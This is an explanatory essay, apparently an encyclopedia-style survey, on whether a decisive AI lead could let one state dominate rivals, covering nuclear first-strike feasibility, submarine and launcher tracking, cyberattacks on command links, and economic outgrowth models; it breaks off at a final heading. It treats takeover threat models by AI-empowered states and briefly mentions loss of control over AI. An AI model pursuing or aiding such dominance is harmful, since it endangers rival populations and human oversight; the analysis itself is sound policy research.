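# How a decisive AI lead could affect rival states, and how well such chains of events can be forecast

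## What a decisive AI lead and a strategic cascade are

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence so large that the company or government holding it could impose its will on every rival. Whether anyone could ever hold one is an open question. The idea began in the philosophy of AI risk and is now also discussed in security policy, mostly in relation to the United States and China. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes a 2024 recommendation by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire human-level AI first. Such a programme would presumably set off a strategic cascade, a chain of reactions in which rival states respond to the programme and other states respond to them.

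### AGI, superintelligence and the size of a lead

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring AGI to perform at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as defined in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "powerful AI" for systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, without distinguishing AGI from superintelligence.

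The distinction matters for rivals, though, because of diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across an economy or among states. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might draw its advantage from diffusing AGI through its economy, which would make building AGI first less important. They think the case for a first-mover military advantage is clearest for superintelligence. Diffusion across borders reduces a state's advantage because it gives rivals the technology.

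An AI lead is the gap between the most advanced AI actor and its nearest rival, measured in capability or in months. The same number of months can mean a large or small gap in capability, depending on how fast AI is improving. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* was read across the technology industry and government, argued that months could be decisive in an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI systems at a rising pace. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. If progress is slow, a lead of the same length means only a somewhat better model. Capability is also hard to measure. Rendall and colleagues contrast AI with planes and missiles, which are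 easier to count. Because the available tests are imprecise, two governments can look at the same gap, including today's, and disagree about its size.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the strongest kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) quotes his definition: technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces the idea to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines. In 2005, Bostrom had written about a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. In his usage, a decisive strategic advantage lets an actor create a singleton.

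What Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine holds that a small AI lead can grow into a decisive one. Once AI systems do most AI research, the leader's better systems also improve faster, so the gap widens by itself. The leader then uses the same systems to develop weapons and defences, until it can easily disarm its opponents and keep them from catching up.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the step from being ahead to being decisively ahead. Proponents of racing seem to assume that some level of capability gives whoever reaches it a decisive advantage over everyone below, including those just one level behind. If progress is more continuous, no single level does that, and the leader would need to be many levels ahead. A competitor that can steal the leader's model weights (the learned parameters of a trained model) can keep closing the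 gap, provided it has the skill to use and improve them. Pimpale adds that systems like today's would probably take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, so several projects might be advancing at once. Most of this dispute depends on how fast AI improves itself. The point about theft depends less on that speed, but a thief also needs chips to run the stolen model, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on the number of chips as well as the quality of the model.

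Later authors have both loosened and narrowed Bostrom's definition. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) adds a looser concept, "major strategic advantage", which requires only enough power to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe means ten million deaths or more. A large nuclear arsenal arguably already meets that threshold without giving its owner control of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* similarly suggests that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because the dominant party may also have to be safe from every existing or future attack.

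On the stricter side, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents, a condition that no government could ever confirm it had met. Pimpale's version is easier to apply. An actor has the advantage if it has both the unilateral ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology, while continuing to develop its own. Bostrom had kept ability and willingness apart. Pimpale joins them because a weapon that its owner would never use gives no leverage: a pathogen that killed 99% of humanity might suit a terrorist group, while for a democracy it is not an option. (A rival still has to guess at the owner's will, and it may guess wrong.)

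Patell and Guest define a decisive advantage as one whose holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and can sustain that position indefinitely, a definition they take from a forthcoming manuscript by Coates. This is the most useful definition for thinking about rival states, because "indefinitely" separates a decisive advantage from a frightening but temporary one. Hendrycks and colleagues make a related distinction. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries, for instance by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact, whereas a state with a "strategic monopoly" could override the deterrent too. Only a strategic monopoly seems to meet Patell and Guest's definition. Katzke and Futerman use the narrower term "decisive military advantage", which requires superintelligence both to bring a very rapid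 leap in military capability and to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones.

Nuclear weapons keep turning up in these definitions because of second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. If both sides have it, neither can expect to gain by attacking. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) dates this condition, mutual assured destruction, to the late 1950s. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the logic in one line. A first strike becomes worth attempting when the value of the prize reaches

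V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage if it fails, and I is the upfront cost. Take D = 100 and I = 1, purely for illustration. A strike that works nine times in ten pays if the prize is worth about 12. A strike that works one time in ten needs a prize of 910. This is why Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, interviewed by 80,000 Hours, treat nuclear deterrence as a check on even the most technologically powerful states. Analysts disagree about whether AI could push π up far enough to remove that check.

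### From a company's model to a state's power

Even the best AI model in the world can have no effect outside its data centre if it isn't put to use. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, draws on interviews with senior national security figures, several of whom cared more about adoption than about the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who argue that even a brilliant design still has to get through procurement and production.

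AI might ease that bottleneck as well. The AI Frontiers version of the Foundation for American Innovation's article raises the possibility that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware by a factor of ten and let the leading state build it quickly. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring one part of the conversion directly, using "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to harness computing for a national purpose and the moment the capacity comes online. A country with more chips, scattered among private owners, could lose a crisis to a country that had fewer but could direct them sooner.

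Those private owners matter a great deal in the United States, because companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, as Patell and Guest observe. A company's lead is therefore not automatically its government's. The government can buy access. In July 2025 the US defence department announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. The government could also take partial control. Aschenbrenner expected it to centralise AGI research, and to partly nationalise AGI development for fear that outsiders would compromise the laboratories.

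The bluntest way to stop a dominant firm is to seize its assets. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) online reading group discussion of Bostrom's chapter, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to begin taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so.

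A rival may react before it knows which of these has happened. Patell and Guest quote research on China's reaction to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently connected Google DeepMind's capabilities with American state power. So a company's lead can alarm a foreign government even when the company's own government has little or no access to its AI.

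### A cascade in five links

Suppose an American developer trains a model that does scientific and engineering research far faster than any model elsewhere. A cascade could then run through five steps, each with some probability of happening if the one before it does.

1. **A developer gains a capability.** The model exists, and for now only the company's staff can use its full abilities.
2. **Its state turns the capability into usable power.** The Pentagon buys access and has the model design drones and undersea sensors, which somebody then has to build and sailors have to learn to use.
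3. **A rival notices and judges it.** Officials in Beijing piece together contracts, published results and intelligence reports. They have to estimate how large the lead is, how long it will last and what Washington intends to do with it.
4. **The rival responds.** China can imitate, offset, bargain, submit or attack.
5. **Third states and markets adjust.** Japan might seek closer access to the American model, a Gulf state might court both sides, and investors might reprice chip companies in Taiwan.

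Most of the controversy is about the fourth link. A rival can imitate the leader by building or stealing a comparable model, or offset the lead by blunting it without matching it. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence's attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent. There is no sharp line between bargaining and submission. Aschenbrenner imagined the United States waiting until its victory was clear and then offering China non-interference and a share of the benefits if it accepted limits on the technology. Any such deal faces a commitment problem, meaning that a state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength against a rival. Even an aggressive leader would have good reason to sound restrained until it was strong enough to act openly.

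A preventive attack is one made now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Against an AI project, it could range from covert sabotage of a training run to a missile strike on a data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider all of these. Strategists usually reserve "preemptive" for a strike against an enemy who seems about to attack, but writers on AI often use the two words interchangeably.

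Real events could happen in a different order from the numbered links. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attack meant to prevent a decisive advantage has to come before the superintelligence is finished, so the rival would be reacting to a forecast of the first link. The links also affect each other, because the way AI improves can change how a rival weighs an attack. Pruet and colleagues compare a world in which AI improves gradually as resources grow with one in which it improves abruptly. When improvement is gradual, the state that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting, but when it is abrupt, waiting may look more dangerous.

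### Predicting a cascade

Conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has occurred. A Chinese attack on American data centres might be very unlikely this decade but fairly likely if Beijing had concluded that permanent American dominance was months away. A conditional forecast estimates the second kind of probability, not how likely the condition is. This is easy to forget in a long cascade, which can never be more probable than its least likely step.

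A forecast gives an event a probability, so that people can check it later. With enough forecasts, they can also check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of events and doesn't need a probability. Katzke, in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, recommends scenarios as a complement to forecasting because he thinks neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods predict this field reliably. Planners can instead ask how a strategy would fare across several plausible futures. Sotala pointed out that relying on a single scenario is a weakness because every added detail also has to come true. A counterfactual is the equivalent for the past, a claim about what would have happened if some event had been different.

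Whether a decisive lead would have large effects is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can predict them. A lead could upend the balance of power through reactions that nobody foresaw, or it could have small effects that were easy to predict. Pruet and colleagues expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations, yet none of the people they interviewed expressed confidence in predicting that future. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect the stakes to be enormous, but they do predict that rivals would sabotage any state that made a bid for dominance.

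## Arguments about military effects on a nuclear-armed rival

The best-known argument that a short AI lead could defeat even a nuclear power is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It begins with the claim that superintelligence would supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Hendrycks and colleagues reason similarly about AI research. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if they sped research up only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

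Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show the effect of a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He infers that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. If research ran at ten times its normal pace, two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition had also already built its equipment and trained with it, so the war is weaker evidence about weapons that exist only as designs.

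Three months of research at ten times the normal speed would produce two and a half years of progress, far short of the Gulf War gap. For a three-month lead to be decisive, research would have to run about a hundred times faster than normal to match that gap, or the leader would need weapons that take very little manufacturing. Aschenbrenner suggests superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces, or a limited drone swarm that threatens its leaders. He calls it plausible that a lead of months would be decisive, but only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He is much more confident that a lead of a couple of years would be.

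Finally, the advantage has to extend to nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that better sensors would locate submarines and mobile launchers, that tiny drones would sabotage weapons behind enemy lines, and that robot factories would produce thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean" and an effective missile shield among possible superweapons, but they note that the American attempt to build such a shield during the Cold War failed. If the advantage does not extend to nuclear forces, the rival could still destroy the leader's cities, even if the leader's conventional forces are far superior.

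### What a disarming strike would require

Strategists call an attack that destroys an opponent's whole nuclear arsenal a "splendid first strike". The attacker would have to destroy or disable submarines, mobile launchers, silos and command links almost simultaneously, and then intercept any missiles the opponent still managed to launch.

Submarines are usually considered the hardest part of a rival's nuclear arsenal to find. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the search covers tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that radar barely works through seawater, and that nuclear submarines are so quiet that some have collided with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation suggests two kinds of satellite. One would use radar to look for the wakes that moving submarines leave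 on the surface, and the other would use lasers to detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, if the sky is clear. Either would detect a submarine only briefly, so underwater drones would have to follow it.

The defender can counter tracking at low cost by jamming sensors, playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its boats close to home where it can guard them. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least the next 20 years. For parts of the 1960s to 1980s, however, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it never came close to being able to destroy all the Soviet submarines at once.

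China and Russia also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI looks more immediately useful for finding these. American intelligence agencies probably collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can examine, and pictures of the launchers China parades through Beijing can be used to train a recognition system. In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be, so narrowing that area also reduces the number of warheads needed. The defender can respond by hanging netting over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster, or moving at night and under cloud. In a crisis it could also shoot at the satellites, which would be far more provocative.

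Missiles in silos are the quickest to launch, but silos don't move and their locations are known. Destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, and AI-assisted engineering might make missiles accurate enough to do it with small warheads. Pimpale estimates that such a strike might kill tens of thousands of people, compared with tens of millions under older plans, and he thinks this would weaken leaders' moral reluctance to order one. The defender can build more silos or adopt launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before anything lands. Launch on warning saves the missiles but requires trusting the sensors. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could hack a warning system outright, but he thinks AI of the kind that now finds software flaws could confuse or delay it.

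An attacker might instead cut the links between leaders and weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyber operations the most plausible way for AI to help with this, mainly because they could buy time for the rest of the strike. Such an attack could be difficult, since the American command system has more than 150 component systems and some states have bunkers 700 metres underground. Even if it succeeded, it might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if the leadership seemed to have been killed.

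A defence against the surviving missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect them, separate warheads from decoys and hit objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound. AI could improve the sorting and perhaps the interceptors. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99% of some 300 drones and missiles. But more than half of those were slow drones, which are much easier to hit than long-range missiles, and the United States is a much larger area to defend. A defence that let through even 1% of 300 nuclear warheads could also lose three cities. Winter-Levy estimates that a shield that might stop North Korea's missiles would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and says it certainly couldn't stop Russia's.

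### Fearon's argument

James Fearon, a political scientist, thinks AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he explains that a state used to have to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, but nuclear weapons removed that requirement. North Korea has 2% of China's population and a minuscule economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares pre-nuclear conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares nuclear conflicts to auctions in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares enough about the outcome.

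Advocates of racing, as *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs their view, expect economic and technological superiority to become military superiority. Fearon accepts this against states without nuclear weapons, but argues that economic growth from AI, however large, wouldn't allow one nuclear power to conquer another. For that, AI would have to provide either the means for a disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he gives several reasons to expect neither.

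The most important obstacle to a disarming strike is that nobody can test one. It would involve thousands of uncertain steps, carried out by sensors, missiles and crews, that would all have to work together the first time. Air traffic systems are also complicated, but their operators can learn from running them. A simulated strike depends on its designers' assumptions about the enemy, and Fearon argues that even a very capable AI would struggle to show that its estimate of success was reliable.

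The defender can also use decoys to multiply the objects that the attacker has to find and identify. Fearon draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who argues that combining all the sensor data may be beyond any computer. Geist also expects AI to improve deception as well as detection. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his idea of a "fog of war machine", which would help deterrence to hold, with the warnings of Hendrycks and colleagues, who list the same machine as a destabilising superweapon. Both could be right, because a machine that hides an arsenal from an attacker could also hide preparations for an attack.

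Randomisation is another protection. If a general picks an attack route by flipping a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will let an enemy predict it before the order goes out. This defence is narrower than the others, because an attacker who can follow a submarine continuously doesn't need to guess where it will go. Air gaps, which physically separate a computer from outside networks, protect command systems against hacking. Radio links would remain a way in, but Fearon expects that strong encryption and random code tables printed on paper could secure them. Crews could also program missiles before launch to need no further contact, though he admits this would be dangerous.

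Even a perfect missile shield would not stop other means of delivering nuclear weapons. A state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy country in advance, or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon notes that if the oceans became transparent, missile submarines could move to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai.

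He allows one exception, which is targeted mind control. If AI made it possible and one side had it first, he isn't sure what anyone could do. He also complains that the debate can turn into Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go, because someone can always answer a countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI. The complaint is fair, but some of his own countermeasures don't exist yet either, and several would take time to build.

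### Timing and willingness

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani reach nearly the same conclusion as Fearon, but they pay more attention to timing. In their 80,000 Hours interview, they say that a window of vulnerability opens if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals adapt. The defender usually has the easier job, because many of its countermeasures are low-tech and it doesn't need AI as good as the attacker's. But some threats would be hard to notice. Rivals could see an effort to fill the ocean with sensors, which would take years, but a sudden improvement in analysing data that spies already collect might leave no outward sign.

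They also doubt that a leader would act on such an advantage. Lalwani imagines someone telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president would have to believe it firmly enough to launch hundreds or thousands of warheads. The United States once had nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union had none, and it didn't use them to disarm its rival.

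They say a very fast AI takeoff, in which systems go from subhuman to superhuman within weeks or months, could change their assessment. Even then, they expect testing, military doctrine and bureaucracy to lag behind the technology, though they can't say by how long.

Academic theorists of deterrence mostly argue that a strike that destroyed most of an arsenal but not all of it would make no difference, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. American policy, however, has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy treats this as a political question, since no technical standard defines unacceptable damage. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy, summarises their position as saying that even a 95% effective strike would leave the geopolitical stakes unchanged.

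### A strike on 200 warheads

Suppose the rival has 200 deliverable warheads. A strike that is 95% effective against each warhead leaves an average of 10, and one that is 99% effective leaves an average of 2. If each warhead's fate is independent, the chance that none survives is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500, for the first strike and 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, for the second. To have a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need to be about 99.95% effective against each one.

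In reality their fates aren't independent. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and if the attacker loses track of the boat, all of them survive together. The averages stay the same however the failures are grouped, but the risks change a great deal:

| How failures are grouped | Average survivors at 95% / 99% | Chance that none survives | Average survivors when any do |
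|---|---|---|---|
| 200 independent warheads | 10 / 2 | 0.0035% / 13% | 10 / 2.3 |
| Ten independent submarines with 20 warheads each | 10 / 2 | 60% / 90% | 25 / 21 |
| One submarine with all 200 | 10 / 2 | 95% / 99% | 200 / 200 |

When warheads are grouped together, a strike is more likely to destroy all of them, but a strike that fails leaves many more. An attacker that knew only that its strike would leave two warheads on average couldn't tell whether it would probably lose two or three cities or had a small chance of losing 200.

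The more serious kind of correlation comes from a mistake that affects the whole strike at once, such as failing to discover a decoy programme. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance of this, in which case half of a 200-weapon arsenal survives, and that the strike is otherwise 99% effective. The average number of survivors is then 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9, of which five come from the unlikely case. Making the strike 99.9% effective when there are no decoys only lowers the average to 5.2. Further work on accuracy gains little, because most of the remaining danger comes from decoys that the attacker doesn't know about and that peacetime tracking might never reveal.

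Missile defence helps if its failures are independent of the first strike's. Interceptors that stop 90% of the surviving warheads would reduce ten to one on average. If each warhead's fate is independent of the others', the chance that none gets through would rise from almost zero to about 37%. But these systems may share equipment. Pimpale proposes using the same radar satellites to find both submarines and mobile launchers, which saves money but would let a rival protect both by learning to blind or fool those satellites.

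### The case that a gap endangers deterrence

Pimpale's reply to the sceptics is mostly about cost. In an article for the online publication AI Frontiers, he argues that disarming strikes have been too expensive, not physically impossible. He illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for a weapon with what the other pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and its interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence doesn't make economic sense. It would if AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. A state that is behind in AI could keep building silos and submarines, but it would spend more on each than the leader spent to neutralise it.

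Pimpale's evidence that AI could cut launch costs tenfold comes from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. Most of this is thinking work that AI might automate. But even if AI made all of it free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the current total, so launch costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would require production costs to fall by roughly 70% to 80% as well. Pimpale gives some reason to think they could fall a long way. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost a few thousand, because so much of the price is testing and design. A tenfold cut still looks optimistic unless robots do much of the building, which his forecast doesn't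 assume.

The cost argument is strong when the defender responds by adding expensive missiles, but weaker when it uses netting, dummy trucks and recorded submarine noise, which cost little and could force the attacker to inspect many more objects. The outcome then depends on whether AI lets the attacker detect these deceptions cheaply, which is where Geist's doubts about combining sensor data matter most.

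Pimpale sees little hope of a treaty, since the leader would have no reason to accept limits that helped only its rival. The rival's other option is to narrow the AI gap itself, for instance by disrupting the leader's supply chain or sabotaging its training runs, but he warns that this would work only if the rival acted early. LawAI presents the dispute as two possibilities: either AGI leaves deterrence intact and the winner of the race won't rule the world, or AGI threatens deterrence and international security is in grave danger whoever wins. A state could still want to win in the second case.

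### Effects below the nuclear level

An AI lead could matter a great deal without threatening a rival's nuclear weapons. Intelligence analysis would probably change first, because it can use data agencies already have. Cyber operations might change soon after. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about attacks on power and water systems, whose operators often can't update old software without interrupting service. Such attacks are one route to what they call subnuclear dominance.

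In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that a commander who fears hidden intrusions in military networks will have less confidence in any complicated operation. If both sides have this fear, they may be slower to start a war. If one side could find every intrusion in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications and targeting, its conventional forces could become much stronger, at least for a while. Fearon doesn't know whether this scenario is realistic.

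Fearon expects AI to favour defenders on the battlefield on balance, because attackers have to cross open ground and better targeting makes that more dangerous. Early adopters could still win particular fights. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and better AI targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He thinks nuclear weapons would do less to prevent these conflicts, because territory at the margins matters less to a nuclear power than its own survival.

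New hardware takes longer, because turning a design into a trained unit requires thousands of small decisions. Winter-Levy says that missile defence systems take years to develop. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter of the same volume, assumes that major militaries would need more than a few years after AGI arrived to integrate it widely. Pimpale expects the big fall in costs by the mid-2030s. None of these estimates is based on measured times for weapons that AI designed, so they can't settle whether a lead of months would be long enough to be useful. But they suggest that a lead which depends on new hardware would have to last for years.

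### Mueller on reality and perception

Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about what AI can do affect stability more than its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain a disarming capability has the same reasons to act as one that is right. Either might expand its arsenal, move to launch on warning or consider a preventive attack. Pimpale, who thinks AI could provide such a capability, agrees that these changes would begin before anyone had finished building it.

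The warhead calculation shows why the fear could be widespread even if no leader would ever order the strike. At 99% effectiveness against 200 independent warheads, the attacker has a 13% chance of complete success. Those are terrible odds for the attacker, but the defender might still find a 13% chance of losing its entire deterrent intolerable. The defender's own estimate could easily be higher, because it can't inspect the attacker's systems. Proof that a splendid first strike would probably fail might therefore reassure an American president but do very little to reassure China's leader.

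Precautions also create risks. Mobile launchers that drive faster have more accidents. A government that fears losing its command links may give lower-ranking officers the authority to fire nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy and Lalwani list such delegation as one way an arms race could make war more likely even if every arsenal remained secure.

A rival's beliefs can also discourage it from acting. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then copy the technology and try to use it better. Attacking American laboratories would then be counterproductive. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control what a private company had built. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces, but he admits that the US government has relatively little influence over how AGI is described. AI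 companies benefit from describing their technology as world-changing because they need to attract investors.

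## Arguments about economic and diplomatic effects

A country can lose power to a rival that never threatens it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China. One is new military capabilities. The others are faster economic growth, influence over the global information environment, downstream political effects, and a large-scale loss of control over the AI itself, which could leave the leading state weaker than before.

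Stokes doubts that building AGI would automatically make either country dominant. The country's companies and agencies would still have to find valuable tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some fields they might not find any. Most of the arguments about economic power are about how quickly a leader could find such tasks and whether its rivals could find them too.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

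Tom Davidson makes the boldest economic claim in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially. If two countries grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes, so an economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times the size. Davidson thinks AGI could break this pattern, because an economy could turn its output directly into more labour by building chips and robots, which would then help to build more of both. The growth rate would rise as the economy got larger. He illustrates this with the equation

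Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k sets how strongly growth responds to size. At any moment the economy grows at the rate kY, so doubling its size also doubles its growth rate.

If two economies of 60 and 40 don't trade with each other and k is 0.005, they start out growing at 30% and 20% a year. After two years they have reached 150 and 67, and the larger one's share of their combined output has risen from 60% to 69%. After three years they have reached 600 and 100, and the share is 86%. The equation can't hold for long, since it gives the larger economy infinite output after three years and four months. Forethought also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

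Trade complicates the argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy. The United States produces about 25% of world output, and if the countries producing the other 75% traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world combined. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, and points out that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to foreign output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be about 73%, close to the 70% he gives. The comparison is loose, since Britain started from a small share and took generations to raise it. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output, so as a bloc they could meet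 the condition today.

### How long the lead would have to last

Even with constant growth rates, the result depends heavily on time. Suppose a country with 25% of world output grows at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. Each year the ratio of its output to theirs rises by a factor of 1.30/1.03, or about 1.26. The ratio starts at one-third and has to reach one, so the country passes half of world output after

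t = ln 3 / ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 4.7 years.

If the others also reach 30% after two years, the ratio stops rising at 0.53, and the leader's share settles near 35%.

| Time for which only the leader grows at 30% | Leader's share of world output afterwards |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 27% |
| 1 year | 30% |
| 2 years | 35% |
| 3 years | 40% |
| 5 years | 52% |
| 10 years | 77% |

The size of the growth gap matters too. A leader growing at 100% a year would pass half of world output in 1.7 years, while one growing at 10% would need nearly 17. Dominance would require far more than half. If the leader grew at 30% a year and the rest of the world at 3%, the leader would take more than 24 years to reach 99% of world output, so Davidson's more extreme outcomes need growth that keeps accelerating.

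In this calculation, the rest of the world still produces about 15% more after 4.7 years than it did at the start. A government that compares its military budget with the leader's would find its relative decline alarming, but its citizens might hardly notice it.

A lead of months would be enough to overtake the rest of the world economically only if factories and robots could multiply extraordinarily fast. In Forethought's example, a company has $1 trillion of physical capital and the rest of the world has $400 trillion. The company would have to double its capital every month to overtake everyone else in nine months. Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI is closer to one doubling a year, although he later wrote that faster growth was more plausible if AI software had already improved itself very rapidly.

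He also suggests that a temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources nobody owns yet, above all solar energy in space. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of that energy and keep it after its rivals caught up in technology. This scenario is much more speculative, and the rivals might try to prevent it.

The worked example assumes that the leader's advantage ends when the others catch up. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) asks whether a short head start could instead reinforce itself. He models two economies that differ in how good their AI is, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. But the follower copies technology, and the leader's advantages decay. Sytsma ran the model 4,000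 times with head starts of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, drawing most of the other assumptions at random from wide ranges.

The gap closed in about 20% of runs, however long the head start. A longer head start mostly made very large gaps more common. When investment responded quickly to productivity, the leader ended up at least 100 times richer within 20 years in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and 62% of runs with a two-year one. When investment responded slowly, the figures were 39% and 58%.

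These percentages describe the model's runs and aren't probabilities of real events. Each run used a random value between −0.30 and 0.50 for how strongly a lead in AI quality tends to shrink or grow by itself. Five-eighths of that range is positive, so Sytsma had built self-reinforcing progress into most of the runs from the start, and 96% of the hundredfold gaps came from runs that had it. In the runs he counted as diverging but that never reached a hundredfold gap, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely and that its owners can deploy it reliably, and it leaves out alliances. Still, Sytsma is right to ask whether the lead keeps growing after the initial head start is over.

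### Ding's case for adoption over invention

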